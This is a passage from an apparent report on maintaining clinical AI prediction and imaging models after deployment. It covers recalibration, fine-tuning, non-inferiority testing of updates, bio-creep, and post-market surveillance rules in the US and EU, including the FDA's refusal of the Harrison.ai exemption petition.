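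Misuse also needs its own remedy. If emergency doctors have begun to treat an unflagged scan as a normal one, a more sensitive model would make the habit less dangerous but would not end it. Awais and Rehman suggest limiting which patients the tool is used for and setting rules for which decisions may depend on its output.

### The ladder of remedies

If the device is receiving the right inputs and being used correctly, the remedies range from changing one setting to removing the tool. The more of the device a remedy changes, the more local data it usually needs and the more retesting it requires. The quantities below are rough guides based on calculations and experiments in this section and the previous one.

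| Remedy | When it suits | Local data needed | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold | The tool ranks patients well but flags too many or too few | Several hundred patients without the condition, and 70 or more with it | Fewer false alarms mean more missed cases, and the reverse |
| Recalibrate | Ranking is good but the percentages are wrong | 100 to 200 patients who had the event | The average becomes right while some groups stay wrong |
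| Fine-tune | Ranking has worsened on local patients or equipment | Usually hundreds of labelled cases or more | Overfitting, and loss of earlier abilities |
| Retrain fully | The relation between inputs and outcome has changed broadly | Thousands of labelled cases or more | The new model may fail in new ways |
| Replace with another product | A competitor does better on the same local cases | A full acceptance test | Unfamiliar errors |
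| Withdraw | No remedy works, or the tool does more harm than good | None beyond the evidence of harm | Patients lose whatever benefit remained |

*Learning from drops*, a review of cancer models that use blood samples, advises choosing a remedy based on the type and size of the decline, any new information and the amount of data available. Changing the threshold is the quickest remedy, but it cannot improve how well the model ranks cases. In the Swiss mammography study, for example, sensitivity on the Philips machines was still poor after they were given a separate threshold. A screening service with this problem could stop using the tool on those machines and keep it on the others. Awais and Rehman consider local threshold changes permissible in some cases, depending on the product, whereas retraining will almost always require the manufacturer's involvement and a regulatory review.

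### How recalibration works

Recalibration leaves the model alone and converts its output afterwards:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

Here p is the model's predicted risk, p′ is the corrected risk, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The intercept, a, moves all the risks up or down, and the slope, b, spreads them out or pulls them together.

Suppose a sepsis score gives a group of patients a risk of 20%, but only 10% of them develop sepsis. The logit of 20% is −1.39 and the logit of 10% is −2.20, so with b left at 1, a must be about −0.81. This correction applies to every patient and multiplies their odds by 0.44. A patient at 40%, whose logit is −0.41, moves to −1.22, a risk of about 23%.

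Adjusting the slope corrects predictions that are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* describes a model with this problem: 75% of the patients it gives a near-100% risk have the event, as do 25% of those it gives a near-0% risk. The ward deterioration system that Kopanitsa followed had a milder version, with a slope of 0.71 after month 6. Setting b to 0.71 would correct it.

| Original risk | After a = −0.81, b = 1 | After a = 0, b = 0.71 |
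|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 11% |
| 20% | 10% | 27% |
| 40% | 23% | 43% |
| 80% | 64% | 73% |

Recalibration can sometimes correct large errors. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. By 2011 it predicted an average risk of 7.6% in Great Britain and Ireland, but only 2.8% of patients died. Correcting this would mean cutting every patient's predicted odds of death by roughly two thirds.

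Estimating a and b takes far fewer cases than training a model, but the estimates can still be unreliable if the sample is small. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the event, the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 12%. If 25 of 250 have it, the range is 7% to 14%, and a correction based on so few patients could make a well-calibrated model worse.

Recalibration with a positive slope doesn't change how a model ranks patients by risk, so it can't restore lost discrimination. It can also hide differences between groups. Suppose a recalibrated model predicts a 10% risk for every patient, but the true risk is 9% for nine tenths of them and 19% for the rest. The average prediction is correct, but the smaller group's true risk is almost twice the predicted risk.

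### Does retraining do better than recalibration?

When new outcomes are scarce, retraining usually does worse. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) provides the clearest comparison. It simulated quarterly updates from 2010 to 2015 to a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant, with each update using only that quarter's patients. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better.

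| Quarterly update | Brier score | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept only | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Method chosen each time by statistical tests | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Full refit | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

A slope of 0.02 means that the differences between the refitted model's predictions were almost entirely noise. Each quarter had about 60 deaths from which to estimate the model's 15 numbers. When the researchers refitted the model on eight quarters of data at a time, seven of them old, its Brier score matched that of recalibration but was never better.

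In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) built a score from a 2015 survey of US school students and updated it for four later surveys, using different amounts of new data. With 250 new responses, refitting lowered the AUC by about 0.04, and correcting the intercept did better than refitting in all 50 repetitions. The intercept correction brought calibration within the researchers' limits in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 responses, and in 92% to 100% with 2,000. About one student in ten reported an attempt, so 1,000 responses contained roughly 100 reported attempts.

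Studies of COVID-19 models support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a system that updated itself whenever its calibration error exceeded a set limit. All the updating methods greatly improved calibration and gave similar AUCs, and correcting only the intercept was almost as good as correcting both intercept and slope. In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, no method was best in every period. Refitting slightly improved discrimination at the first evaluation (0.93 against 0.92 without updating) but reduced it at the second (0.91 against 0.94).

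Refitting can also produce a model that clinicians would find hard to accept. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* updated a lung-surgery model for a Chinese hospital. A full refit raised the AUC only from 0.694 to 0.703, a difference that chance could easily explain, but it made open-chest surgery lower the predicted risk instead of raising it.

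All of these models use a modest number of recorded facts about each patient, so the results probably apply well to sepsis and deterioration scores but less well to software that reads images. Most of the results also come from models that still ranked patients about as well as before. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* reports the opposite case. The system reads emergency department notes, and at a second hospital its sensitivity and positive predictive value fell while its probabilities stayed well calibrated, which left nothing for recalibration to correct. A model retrained only on the second hospital's notes matched the performance at the original site only when it used all six years of notes, and the researchers estimated that gathering that data would take 6,320 person-hours.

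### Choosing the smallest adequate update

In 2019 Davis and colleagues published a procedure for choosing how to update a model. It uses recent cases to test options ranging from no change, through recalibration, to a full refit. It scores each option on patients left out of the fitting, so that a complicated update does not score better just by fitting noise. It then picks the simplest option whose accuracy is not clearly worse than the best.

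The researchers later used the procedure to maintain a model that predicts kidney injury after heart catheterization. According to *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, the procedure called for one retraining and two recalibrations in six years. The maintained model was better calibrated than both the original model and one retrained every year.

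Automatic selection still needs enough cases. The lung-transplant study used statistical tests, an older method with the same aim. When each update used one quarter's data, the tests led to a full refit five times out of 24, and the result was nearly as bad as refitting every time. Using two quarters' data per update raised the calibration slope from 0.12 to 0.75. A hospital that uses automatic selection should therefore set a minimum number of events below which it considers only recalibration.

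### What happens when a model is fine-tuned on local data

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new cases. *ReclAIm* (2025), a software tool for correcting decline in imaging models, offers several ways to do this. Retraining every parameter adapts the model most but has the highest risk of "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of earlier abilities. Training only the final layer, which turns the model's internal summary of an image into an answer, has little of that risk but can correct only minor shifts. Freezing the early layers and training the later ones is a compromise.

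Experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave mixed results. *Deep learning for freezing of gait assessment using inertial measurement units* reported some of the best. It tested a model that uses body-worn sensors to detect when patients suddenly become unable to step forward. Across six outside groups of patients, fine-tuning raised the model's agreement with experts on the time spent frozen from about 0.56 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect. The gains levelled off after about 50 minutes of labelled recordings. A model trained from scratch levelled off at 0.71 after 90 minutes.

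*External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* reports that local adaptation of a nursing-home model that predicts disability recovered much of the model's lost discrimination but did not fully restore it in the main evaluation.

Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning their ultrasound model on two images made it significantly worse. Errors fell as the number of images grew, but even 27 images gave no significant improvement over the unmodified model. The study tested on only 18 patients, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

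A gain in overall accuracy can also hide worse results for patients with the most serious disease. Nomiya, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions*, took a model from one Japanese hospital that classifies bowel growths and tested it at another, where it correctly classified 71.1% of small image patches. They then fine-tuned a general-purpose image model on the second hospital's own cases and reached 77.0%. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy would have adopted this local model, even though it recognised fewer patches of high-grade precancerous growths and deeply invasive cancer than the imported one.

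In the Toronto study, Subasri and colleagues found that fine-tuning on more and more data from community hospitals steadily worsened results at academic hospitals. A hospital group that runs one version everywhere could therefore improve the tool at some sites while making it worse at others. Checks on the whole population won't reveal this, yet *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes maintaining one model for all patients as current practice.

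Forgetting can be severe. In *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026), a model that answers questions about medical images was fine-tuned on one dataset and then on pathology questions from a different field. Performance on the first dataset dropped by more than 50% with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of added parameters, and by 5% with the paper's proposed method. Few hospitals would change a tool's subject so abruptly, so these figures are closer to a worst case.

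One remedy is to retrain the model on a mix of new data and some of the original training data, as *Data Efficiency and Transfer Robustness in Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2025) does for a model that outlines cells. Normally only the manufacturer has the original data. Data from elsewhere also helps when there are few local cases. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared intensive-care models trained on 250 to 16,000 local cases, with and without 55,832 outside cases. Adding the outside cases gave all the models a much higher starting level of performance.

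### Learning from outcomes that the device has changed

Updating can also make a model underestimate risk if its alerts have helped staff prevent the events it predicts. Suppose a deterioration score gives 400 patients a risk of 20%, and 80 of them would deteriorate without an alert. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 40 of those events, so the record shows 40 events among 400 patients, or 10%.

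These numbers are the same as in the recalibration example, so the formula would again give an intercept of −0.81 and lower the patients' predicted risk to 10%. A retrained model would make a similar prediction. If the hospital alerts staff at 15%, these patients would no longer trigger an alert. They would lose the early treatment, and their actual risk would return to 20%.

Whoever updates the model cannot distinguish this situation from real overestimation using predictions and outcomes alone. They also need figures adjusted for treatment, or outcomes from a hold-out group. The problem hardly arises for the haemorrhage tool, because moving a scan up the list does not change whether the patient is already bleeding.

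### Testing a new version

An updated model needs to be tested on patients whose data were not used to build it. This separation is easy to get wrong. Nomiya and colleagues' earlier study cut each bowel image into overlapping patches and divided the patches between training and testing, so pieces of the same growth could appear in both sets. It reported patch accuracy of 88% to 96%. In the new study, the researchers kept all patches from one growth in the same set and stopped using the old figures as a benchmark. For hospital data, the safest rule is to keep all of a patient's scans in the same set.

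The test should also run both versions on the same patients. In the example hospital's silent month, the two versions disagreed on eight of the 100 haemorrhages, and the new one detected two more overall. Those data rule out a drop in the detection rate of more than about 2.6 percentage points. Testing each version on different patients would have required about twice as many haemorrhages for the same precision.

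The hospital or manufacturer must decide beforehand how large a loss is tolerable. Statisticians call this limit a non-inferiority margin. The new version passes if the data rule out, with 95% confidence, a loss larger than the margin. Suppose the two versions are equally sensitive overall and disagree on 8% of haemorrhages. An 80% chance of passing then requires approximately:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.08 ÷ margin²

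| Largest tolerable loss in sensitivity | Haemorrhages needed | Time at the example hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 50 | 2 weeks |
| 5 points | 200 | 2 months |
| 2 points | 1,240 | 1 year |
| 1 point | 4,950 | 4 years |

One hospital can realistically rule out a loss of five points, and its fixed test set of 200 haemorrhages is just large enough for this. Only a manufacturer with data from many hospitals can rule out a loss of one or two points. Limits for subgroups have to be wider. For a subgroup with five haemorrhages a month, ruling out even a ten-point loss takes ten months, so a hospital would do better to ask the manufacturer for pooled subgroup results and to examine its own newly missed cases individually.

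Sensitivity and specificity each need a non-inferiority margin. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) defines an acceptable update as one that is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. The example hospital's new version lowered specificity from 95% to 92%, so it would fail with a two-point margin, whatever it gained in sensitivity. The department could still accept that trade, but it should set a wider margin before seeing the results.

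### How small permitted losses add up

Suppose the test allows each new version to be one percentage point less sensitive than the version before it. A tool that starts at 90% sensitivity could fall to 80% after ten updates, even though every version passed. At the example hospital, missed haemorrhages would double from 10 to 20 a month.

Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It can also happen when each new drug need only be about as good as the last. Feng and colleagues simulated it for AI devices. In their simulation, a manufacturer kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which one got worse. The permitted loss was five points. The table shows the averages after 200 rounds.

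| Rule for accepting a version | Versions approved, including the original | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 1.0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Compare with the latest version only | 9.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Compare with the original | 2.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Compare with every earlier approved version, with a limit on total errors | 2.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |

The simulated manufacturer was designed to exploit the rules, so the simulation shows a weakness in comparing each update only with the latest version, not how often real products decline. Real updates often improve performance, as the newer Transpara version did on average. Still, a manufacturer could cause the same decline unintentionally, for instance by using fewer inputs to make a product cheaper.

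Comparing each new version with the original prevents small declines from accumulating, but it does not protect later improvements. If a tool rises from 90% to 94%, a version at 89% would still be within one point of the original. In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved. Sensitivity ended at 75% when new versions were compared with the original, and at 80% when they were compared with the latest version or with all earlier ones. A sensible rule is therefore to compare each new version with both the original and the best version so far. The hospital should keep every version's outputs on its fixed test set for these comparisons, because the manufacturer may no longer supply the old software.

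### Repeated tests and reused test data

Repeated acceptance tests let some bad versions through by chance, just as repeated monitoring tests raise false alarms. Feng and colleagues' strictest rule gives the manufacturer an error budget. Each test uses part of it, and the manufacturer gets that part back once the test falls outside a moving window. In their simulations, the expected number of bad approvals within a window of 15 rounds could not exceed 0.2.

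Reusing the same test patients makes the problem worse. Suppose a manufacturer tries 20 versions, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, on the same 100 haemorrhages. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 95% by chance. Real versions share many errors, so the exaggeration is smaller, but a developer who keeps adjusting a model after seeing its results will gradually fit it to those patients.

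Feng and colleagues avoid this by testing only on data collected after the manufacturer has proposed the version. A hospital can do the same by running the new version silently for a month, deciding whether to accept it based on those results, and using its fixed test set mainly to catch major faults. If new cases are too rare, the hospital can limit how many times anyone may use the fixed set, withhold individual patients' results from the developer, and report only whether the version passed.

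Stricter rules delay good updates as well as bad ones. When the simulated manufacturer simply retrained on growing data, average sensitivity over the period was 92% if every update was accepted, compared with 83% under the error budget. By the end, sensitivity had reached about 95% under both rules.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up paper, stresses that the error budget also assumes a fairly stable population. This limitation matters because drift is often the reason for updating. When the relative merits of versions kept changing in Feng and colleagues' simulation, average sensitivity was 69% under the strict rule and 71% with no updates. The researchers suggest that experts review the device thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic rules used only in between.

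### How often should a device change?

More frequent updating brings small gains if the update is simple. In the lung-transplant study, recalibrating the intercept every quarter gave a Brier score of 0.113, compared with 0.114 when it was done every two years. Subasri and colleagues found that updating when a monitor detected a shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. Some established scores are still updated at fixed intervals. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* reports that QRISK, which estimates the risk of heart disease and stroke, is updated every year.

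Each change causes problems for clinicians. A patient whose predicted risk was 20% last week may be at 10% today with no change in health, and may no longer qualify for treatment if the cut-off is 15%. Staff who have learned roughly what a score means must learn it again. The hospital must also repeat its acceptance test and reset its warning limits. A haemorrhage tool with a new model every quarter would be under test for most of the year, because ruling out a five-point loss takes two months of new cases.

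The evidence supports making different changes at different speeds. A broken image feed or a dangerous fault needs correcting at once. A model can be recalibrated whenever its calibration crosses a limit, provided there are enough events and treatment has not distorted them. Introducing a new model once a year is probably often enough unless accuracy has clearly fallen, and manufacturers would do better to release several small improvements together.

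## What monitoring do regulators require after a device is on sale?

Manufacturers in the United States, the European Union and Great Britain must all investigate complaints and report serious incidents. EU and British law also requires them to plan how they will gather experience with each device and to write regular reports on it. As of December 2026, none of the three has a general rule in force requiring scheduled tests of installed AI devices against a reference standard. The closest provision is Article 72 of the EU AI Act, which will apply to medical devices from August 2028.

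Much of what regulators have published on monitoring is not law. Draft and final FDA guidance both contain recommendations, as does guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), the committee of national authorities that advises on EU device law. Consultations, legislative proposals and government responses do not yet impose any obligations.

### United States: incident reports, quality systems and occasional orders

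Under the FDA's Medical Device Reporting rule, a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Reporting malfunctions is optional for them.

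Manufacturers must also run a quality system. New FDA rules for these systems took effect on 2 February 2026 and adopt the international standard ISO 13485, which requires a manufacturer to collect feedback after sale, handle complaints, analyse the data and correct the causes of problems. The standard sets no sample size or schedule for measuring a model's accuracy, though a conscientious manufacturer might conclude that it needs accuracy figures from hospitals to meet these requirements properly. The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 doctors and medical physicists, has asked the FDA to consider clarifying how the rules apply to drift, retraining triggers, bias and variation in real-world performance, which suggests that the rules are unclear on these points.

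Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can also order a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a particular device already on sale, for instance if its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The manufacturer then has 30 days to submit a plan, and the FDA can normally require up to three years of surveillance. The FDA could use such an order to require repeated accuracy tests at several hospitals.

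The FDA is unlikely to use this power on hundreds of AI devices. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025), a paper for the think tank Paragon Health Institute, reports that the agency has described its authority here as limited and its resources as inadequate for a significant expansion. Coleman proposes scrutinising only devices whose outputs give objective grounds for concern. That would save effort, but somebody would first have to measure the outputs.

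The FDA can also set conditions for specific devices. Most AI devices on its list are of moderate risk, and for these it sets "special controls", which are requirements for one type of device. For radiology software they mainly concern testing before sale and labelling, but the FDA can include work after sale. In January 2024 it authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps primary-care doctors assess suspicious skin lesions, and required the manufacturer to test it further in patients representative of the US population. The earlier studies had included few melanomas from groups in which the disease is rare. The FDA can also make a later study a condition of premarket approval, though few AI devices take that route, and one extra study falls far short of recurring validation.

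### What the FDA has recommended, asked and commissioned

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life. It advises manufacturers to watch for changes in the device's performance, its inputs and how people use it. It also advises them to describe in their monitoring plans how they will collect and analyse data, release corrections and tell users what they have found. It is unclear whether the FDA has since finalised this guidance. A final version would be a firmer guide to what FDA reviewers hope to see, but it would not make monitoring compulsory.

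The law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes how the FDA moved from the idea of a new regulatory pathway for adaptive algorithms towards detailed recommendations for a device's entire life cycle.

From 30 September to 1 December 2025, FDA took public comment on how organisations measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) covers six topics, including which measures organisations use, where the data come from, what triggers a closer evaluation and how organisations respond when performance falls. FDA was most interested in methods that clinics already use at scale. It acknowledged that many AI devices undergo mainly retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in a changing environment. FDA said the request was neither draft nor final guidance and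 proposed no change of policy.

Some lawyers doubt that the FDA could turn the answers into requirements. Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*, asks what legal authority the agency would have to impose new requirements on devices it has already authorised without them, and argues that new obligations for AI devices alone would need a change in the statute. This objection is stronger against a general rule for AI than against rules for specific types of device, because the FDA can already use special controls to treat different types differently, although writing special controls for each type would be slow.

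In the most recent step, the FDA has contracted the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use, ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, said in November 2026. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build the method, which is meant to measure performance over time where clinicians use the tools. The details of the contract rest on Schabacker's remarks, and Health Data Management reports that he gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI and has begun to receive reports. The contract puts no duty on manufacturers or hospitals, but a method that worked in ordinary hospitals would remove one practical objection to creating such a duty.

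### Why event reports miss a loss of accuracy

If the haemorrhage tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, it misses 20 haemorrhages a month at the example hospital instead of 10. A radiologist still reads every scan and finds nearly all of the haemorrhages the tool missed, so most patients come to no harm and nobody has an injury to report.

The rule on malfunctions does little to expose the failure. The FDA defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications, including the claims in the labelling, or otherwise to perform as intended. This tool's labelling gives a sensitivity of 90%, so any single missed haemorrhage is consistent with the claim. The failure becomes visible only when someone counts the misses among the 100 or so haemorrhages confirmed in a month, which doesn't happen at a hospital that does no audit.

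If one of the extra misses leads to a harmful delay, staff may blame a busy night rather than the tool. If someone does report it, the report goes into a database that doesn't record how many scans the tool processed, so three reports could mean three failures in 3,000 scans or in three million.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Boris Babic and colleagues examined the FDA's event reports for about 950 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. They concluded that the reporting system is insufficient for judging whether such devices are safe and effective, partly because it was designed around faults in individual products, whereas drift is a change in the relation between a product and its surroundings.

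The American College of Radiology describes the same problem among radiologists. The FDA's database, MAUDE, depends on people choosing to report problems. Radiologists who disagree with an AI result rarely think it serious enough to interrupt their work and report it, and their reading software offers no quick way to do so. They just write the correct finding in the patient's report instead. The College wants a separate channel through which hospitals and registries can report performance problems directly to the FDA.

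In Britain, too, respondents to a national commission on AI regulation described under-reporting, inconsistent reports and a lack of awareness of the Yellow Card scheme, according to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* adds that many clinicians do not know the scheme covers AI devices.

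Event reports are better for finding conspicuous faults, such as software that attaches one patient's result to another patient's scan. A regulator needs to learn of these faults quickly, and one report may be enough to alert it. A low number of reports is very weak evidence that a device's sensitivity has not fallen.

### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, whose software reads chest X-rays and brain CTs, proposed replacing some of the FDA's checks before sale with monitoring afterwards. It petitioned the agency, through the firm Rubrum Advising, to exempt certain radiology products from the 510(k) process. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* dates the petition to 22 October. The FDA published it on 29 December and took comments until 27 February 2026.

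The exemption would have covered four types of software: programs that detect suspicious areas, programs that help diagnose them, programs that do both, and triage tools like the haemorrhage detector. A manufacturer with one earlier clearance for a product of this general kind could have launched others without a new 510(k). For a triage tool, the earlier clearance would have had to be for triage too. Carey notes in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that the ordinary route would have stayed open.

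In return, the manufacturer would have accepted new special controls. It would have had to:

- write and carry out a post-market plan that included performance monitoring
- let users export the AI's results
- make the instructions available inside the software
- sell only to sites with a training programme for the device, where the main users were qualified to interpret the images without it

The existing rules on quality systems, registration and each device type would have continued to apply.

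Harrison.ai bases its case on access, saying in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. It also says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the country, far less than in Europe or the Asia-Pacific region. The company wants to sell software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings at once, but its nine FDA clearances cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CTs. It cites its own petition for both US figures. Low use could also have other causes, such as the lack of payment for using AI.

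### What the comments said

The FDA received 48 comments on the petition. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that most opposed it. The consultancy Innolitics (2026) read 20 of the comments and counted six in favour, eight conditionally in favour and six against. The accounts may differ because Innolitics read fewer than half of the comments, or because some readers would count heavily qualified support as opposition.

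In its comment, the American College of Radiology neither endorsed nor opposed the petition, but made ten recommendations for the FDA to follow if it granted a modified version. Members the College consulted expected most manufacturers to act in good faith, but worried that companies with little experience of FDA processes or radiology would make poor decisions about which products qualified. They also worried that many products might arrive at once, faster than the agency could find and correct problems.

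Members also feared that the exemption would in effect move responsibility for checking safety to hospitals without paying them for it. US radiology providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. A large institution might absorb the cost, but most practices, especially small ones, would have to rely on what the manufacturer told them.

Some of the College's conditions limited who would qualify. For example, a clearance for software that reads flat chest X-rays should not cover software that reads three-dimensional chest CTs, and a clearance for a narrow model should not normally cover a product built on a broad general-purpose one. Under other conditions, the FDA would carry out random and targeted audits of how manufacturers monitor their products after sale, and manufacturers would publish summaries of their monitoring plans and results, partly because exempted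 products would no longer have the public summaries that accompany 510(k) clearances.

The most demanding condition was that each exempted device work with an independent national registry that compares a hospital's results with national benchmarks. Manufacturers would be allowed to sell only to sites that had agreed by contract to take part for the life of the device. This would have been the strictest monitoring requirement for AI devices in any of the three jurisdictions. The College had an interest in the outcome because it runs such a registry, Assess-AI, which it offered as an example. The argument for outside comparison holds regardless of who runs the registry, because a manufacturer that monitors its own product has an obvious reason to be slow to find fault with it.

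### Why the FDA refused

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Its first objection was that an earlier clearance does not show that a manufacturer is proficient in the processes that produced the cleared device, much less that those processes would suit a different one. For example, software that marks a suspicious area needs different tests from software that scores an area the user has already chosen. The FDA also wrote that, for one product code, it had put each submission on hold before clearing it over a period of several years, partly because of deficiencies in the performance tests or their results. Many of those manufacturers already had a clearance for similar software.

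The FDA also objected to the petition's post-market plans. Each manufacturer would have assessed its device's risks and decided what monitoring was proportionate, and the FDA would have had no way to evaluate individual plans. A manufacturer could have met the plan's requirements by meeting a limit it had set itself.

The petition had argued that radiologists would readily notice changes in a device by looking at the images or through routine tests. The FDA rejected this because, in breast screening, a doctor often cannot tell a true positive from a false one without a biopsy, and for an individual patient the truth may emerge only after the AI has contributed to a misdiagnosis. The FDA's argument is convincing for mammography, where the answer can take a year or more. It is weaker for the haemorrhage tool, since a radiologist usually settles the diagnosis the same day. Even there, a radiologist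 who notices individual errors may not notice that their rate has doubled.

Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the submissions that the FDA put on hold. The company suggests that if every submission fails at first, including those from experienced manufacturers, the evidence standard itself should be reviewed. Both readings fit the figure, which covers only submissions under one product code that the FDA eventually cleared. A hold is a request for more information, not a final refusal. We would need to know how many products improved because of the holds to judge whether they protected patients.

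The FDA suggested that manufacturers could achieve some of the petition's aims with a predetermined change control plan. Harrison.ai replied that the main obstacle is the evidence needed to bring software that detects many findings to market, and that such plans, as the FDA now runs them, don't remove it. The company now wants the FDA to rely mainly on tests of the software alone instead of costly studies in which many radiologists read the same cases with and without it. It also wants the agency to give more weight to data from other countries.

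The petition that the FDA refused would have made a performance monitoring plan a legal condition for the products it would have exempted. Products that go through the ordinary 510(k) process generally have no such condition, so the refusal generally left these products without a monitoring requirement. The FDA had good reason not to accept unreviewed plans as a substitute for its own review, but it could keep the review and add a monitoring requirement for these device types. None of its reported reasons for the refusal is an objection to doing both.

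### European Union: surveillance under the Medical Device Regulation

EU law requires more of manufacturers than US law does. Article 83 of the Medical Device Regulation requires a manufacturer to actively and systematically gather and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its life, rather than just wait for complaints. Article 84 requires a written plan, which must include suitable indicators and threshold values for judging whether the device's benefits still outweigh its risks. The plan must also cover clinical follow-up, meaning the continued collection of clinical data from patients, or justify leaving it out.

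The manufacturer must then report its findings at intervals that depend on the device's risk class. The haemorrhage tool would probably be in class IIa or IIb.

| Risk class | Report | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|---|
| I (lowest) | Surveillance report (Article 85) | When necessary |
| IIa | Periodic safety update report (Article 86) | Every two years |
| IIb and III | Periodic safety update report (Article 86) | Every year |

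A periodic safety update report must include sales volumes and, where practicable, how often people use the device. The FDA's event database lacks these figures, which are needed to calculate the rate of adverse events per device sold or per use.

Under Article 87, manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died or there is a serious threat to public health. A deterioration in a device's performance counts as an incident, and an incident can be serious even if it led to harm only indirectly. A wrong output that delays treatment can therefore be a serious incident.

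Article 88 comes closest to covering drift. If less serious incidents become significantly more frequent or more severe than the manufacturer expected, and this could change the balance of benefits and risks, the manufacturer must report the trend. A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% looks like such a trend, but the manufacturer can report it only if it learns of the missed haemorrhages, and it usually learns only of those that a hospital has found and passed on.

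Even with complete data, a manufacturer could miss a problem at one hospital. Suppose 50 hospitals like the one in the example use the tool, and together they confirm 5,000 haemorrhages a month. At 90% sensitivity, the tool misses about 500. If sensitivity at one hospital falls to 80% after it buys a new scanner, the total rises to 510. The total typically varies by about 20 a month by chance, so the manufacturer would see nothing unusual. Analysing each hospital or scanner model separately could reveal the problem, but under the regulation the manufacturer chooses whether to plan for this, subject to what its notified body will accept.

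EU law requires surveillance but leaves the measurement of accuracy to each manufacturer's plan. A manufacturer might draw random samples every quarter, as the Indian retinal study did, or rely on complaints and published literature. A manufacturer that relies on complaints and literature could struggle to show that its surveillance is systematic enough if the device's errors seldom produce complaints.

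### What the AI Act will add, and when

The EU AI Act classes an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, which covers most such devices above class I. Article 72 requires the manufacturer of a high-risk system to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The manufacturer must be able to judge from these data whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including the Article 15 requirement for an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy. That judgement seems to require measuring accuracy in use.

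The duty still has gaps. Article 72 sets no interval or sample size, and it doesn't require separate figures for each hospital. It refers to data that deployers may provide, which is weaker than a right to obtain confirmed diagnoses from them. (Deployers have monitoring duties of their own under the Act, which bear on who should own the process.)

Article 72 of the AI Act lets a manufacturer build the Act's monitoring requirements into the surveillance system it already runs under device law. MDCG 2025-6, the MDCG's non-binding guidance from June 2025 on how the two laws fit together, encourages this. For the haemorrhage tool, a single plan could cover the usual complaints and incidents as well as accuracy by scanner model, changes in the incoming images and interactions with other AI software. Manufacturers would continue to report serious incidents that harm patients through the device-law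 system, so they would not have to report each one twice.

In *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, Khan and Saeed (2026) propose a single process that runs from design to monitoring and changes, with a document at each stage that an auditor can inspect. They argue that continuous compliance suits medical AI better than one assessment at market entry. They based the framework on the legal texts and illustrated it with invented cases, so nobody yet knows how much work it would take a real manufacturer.

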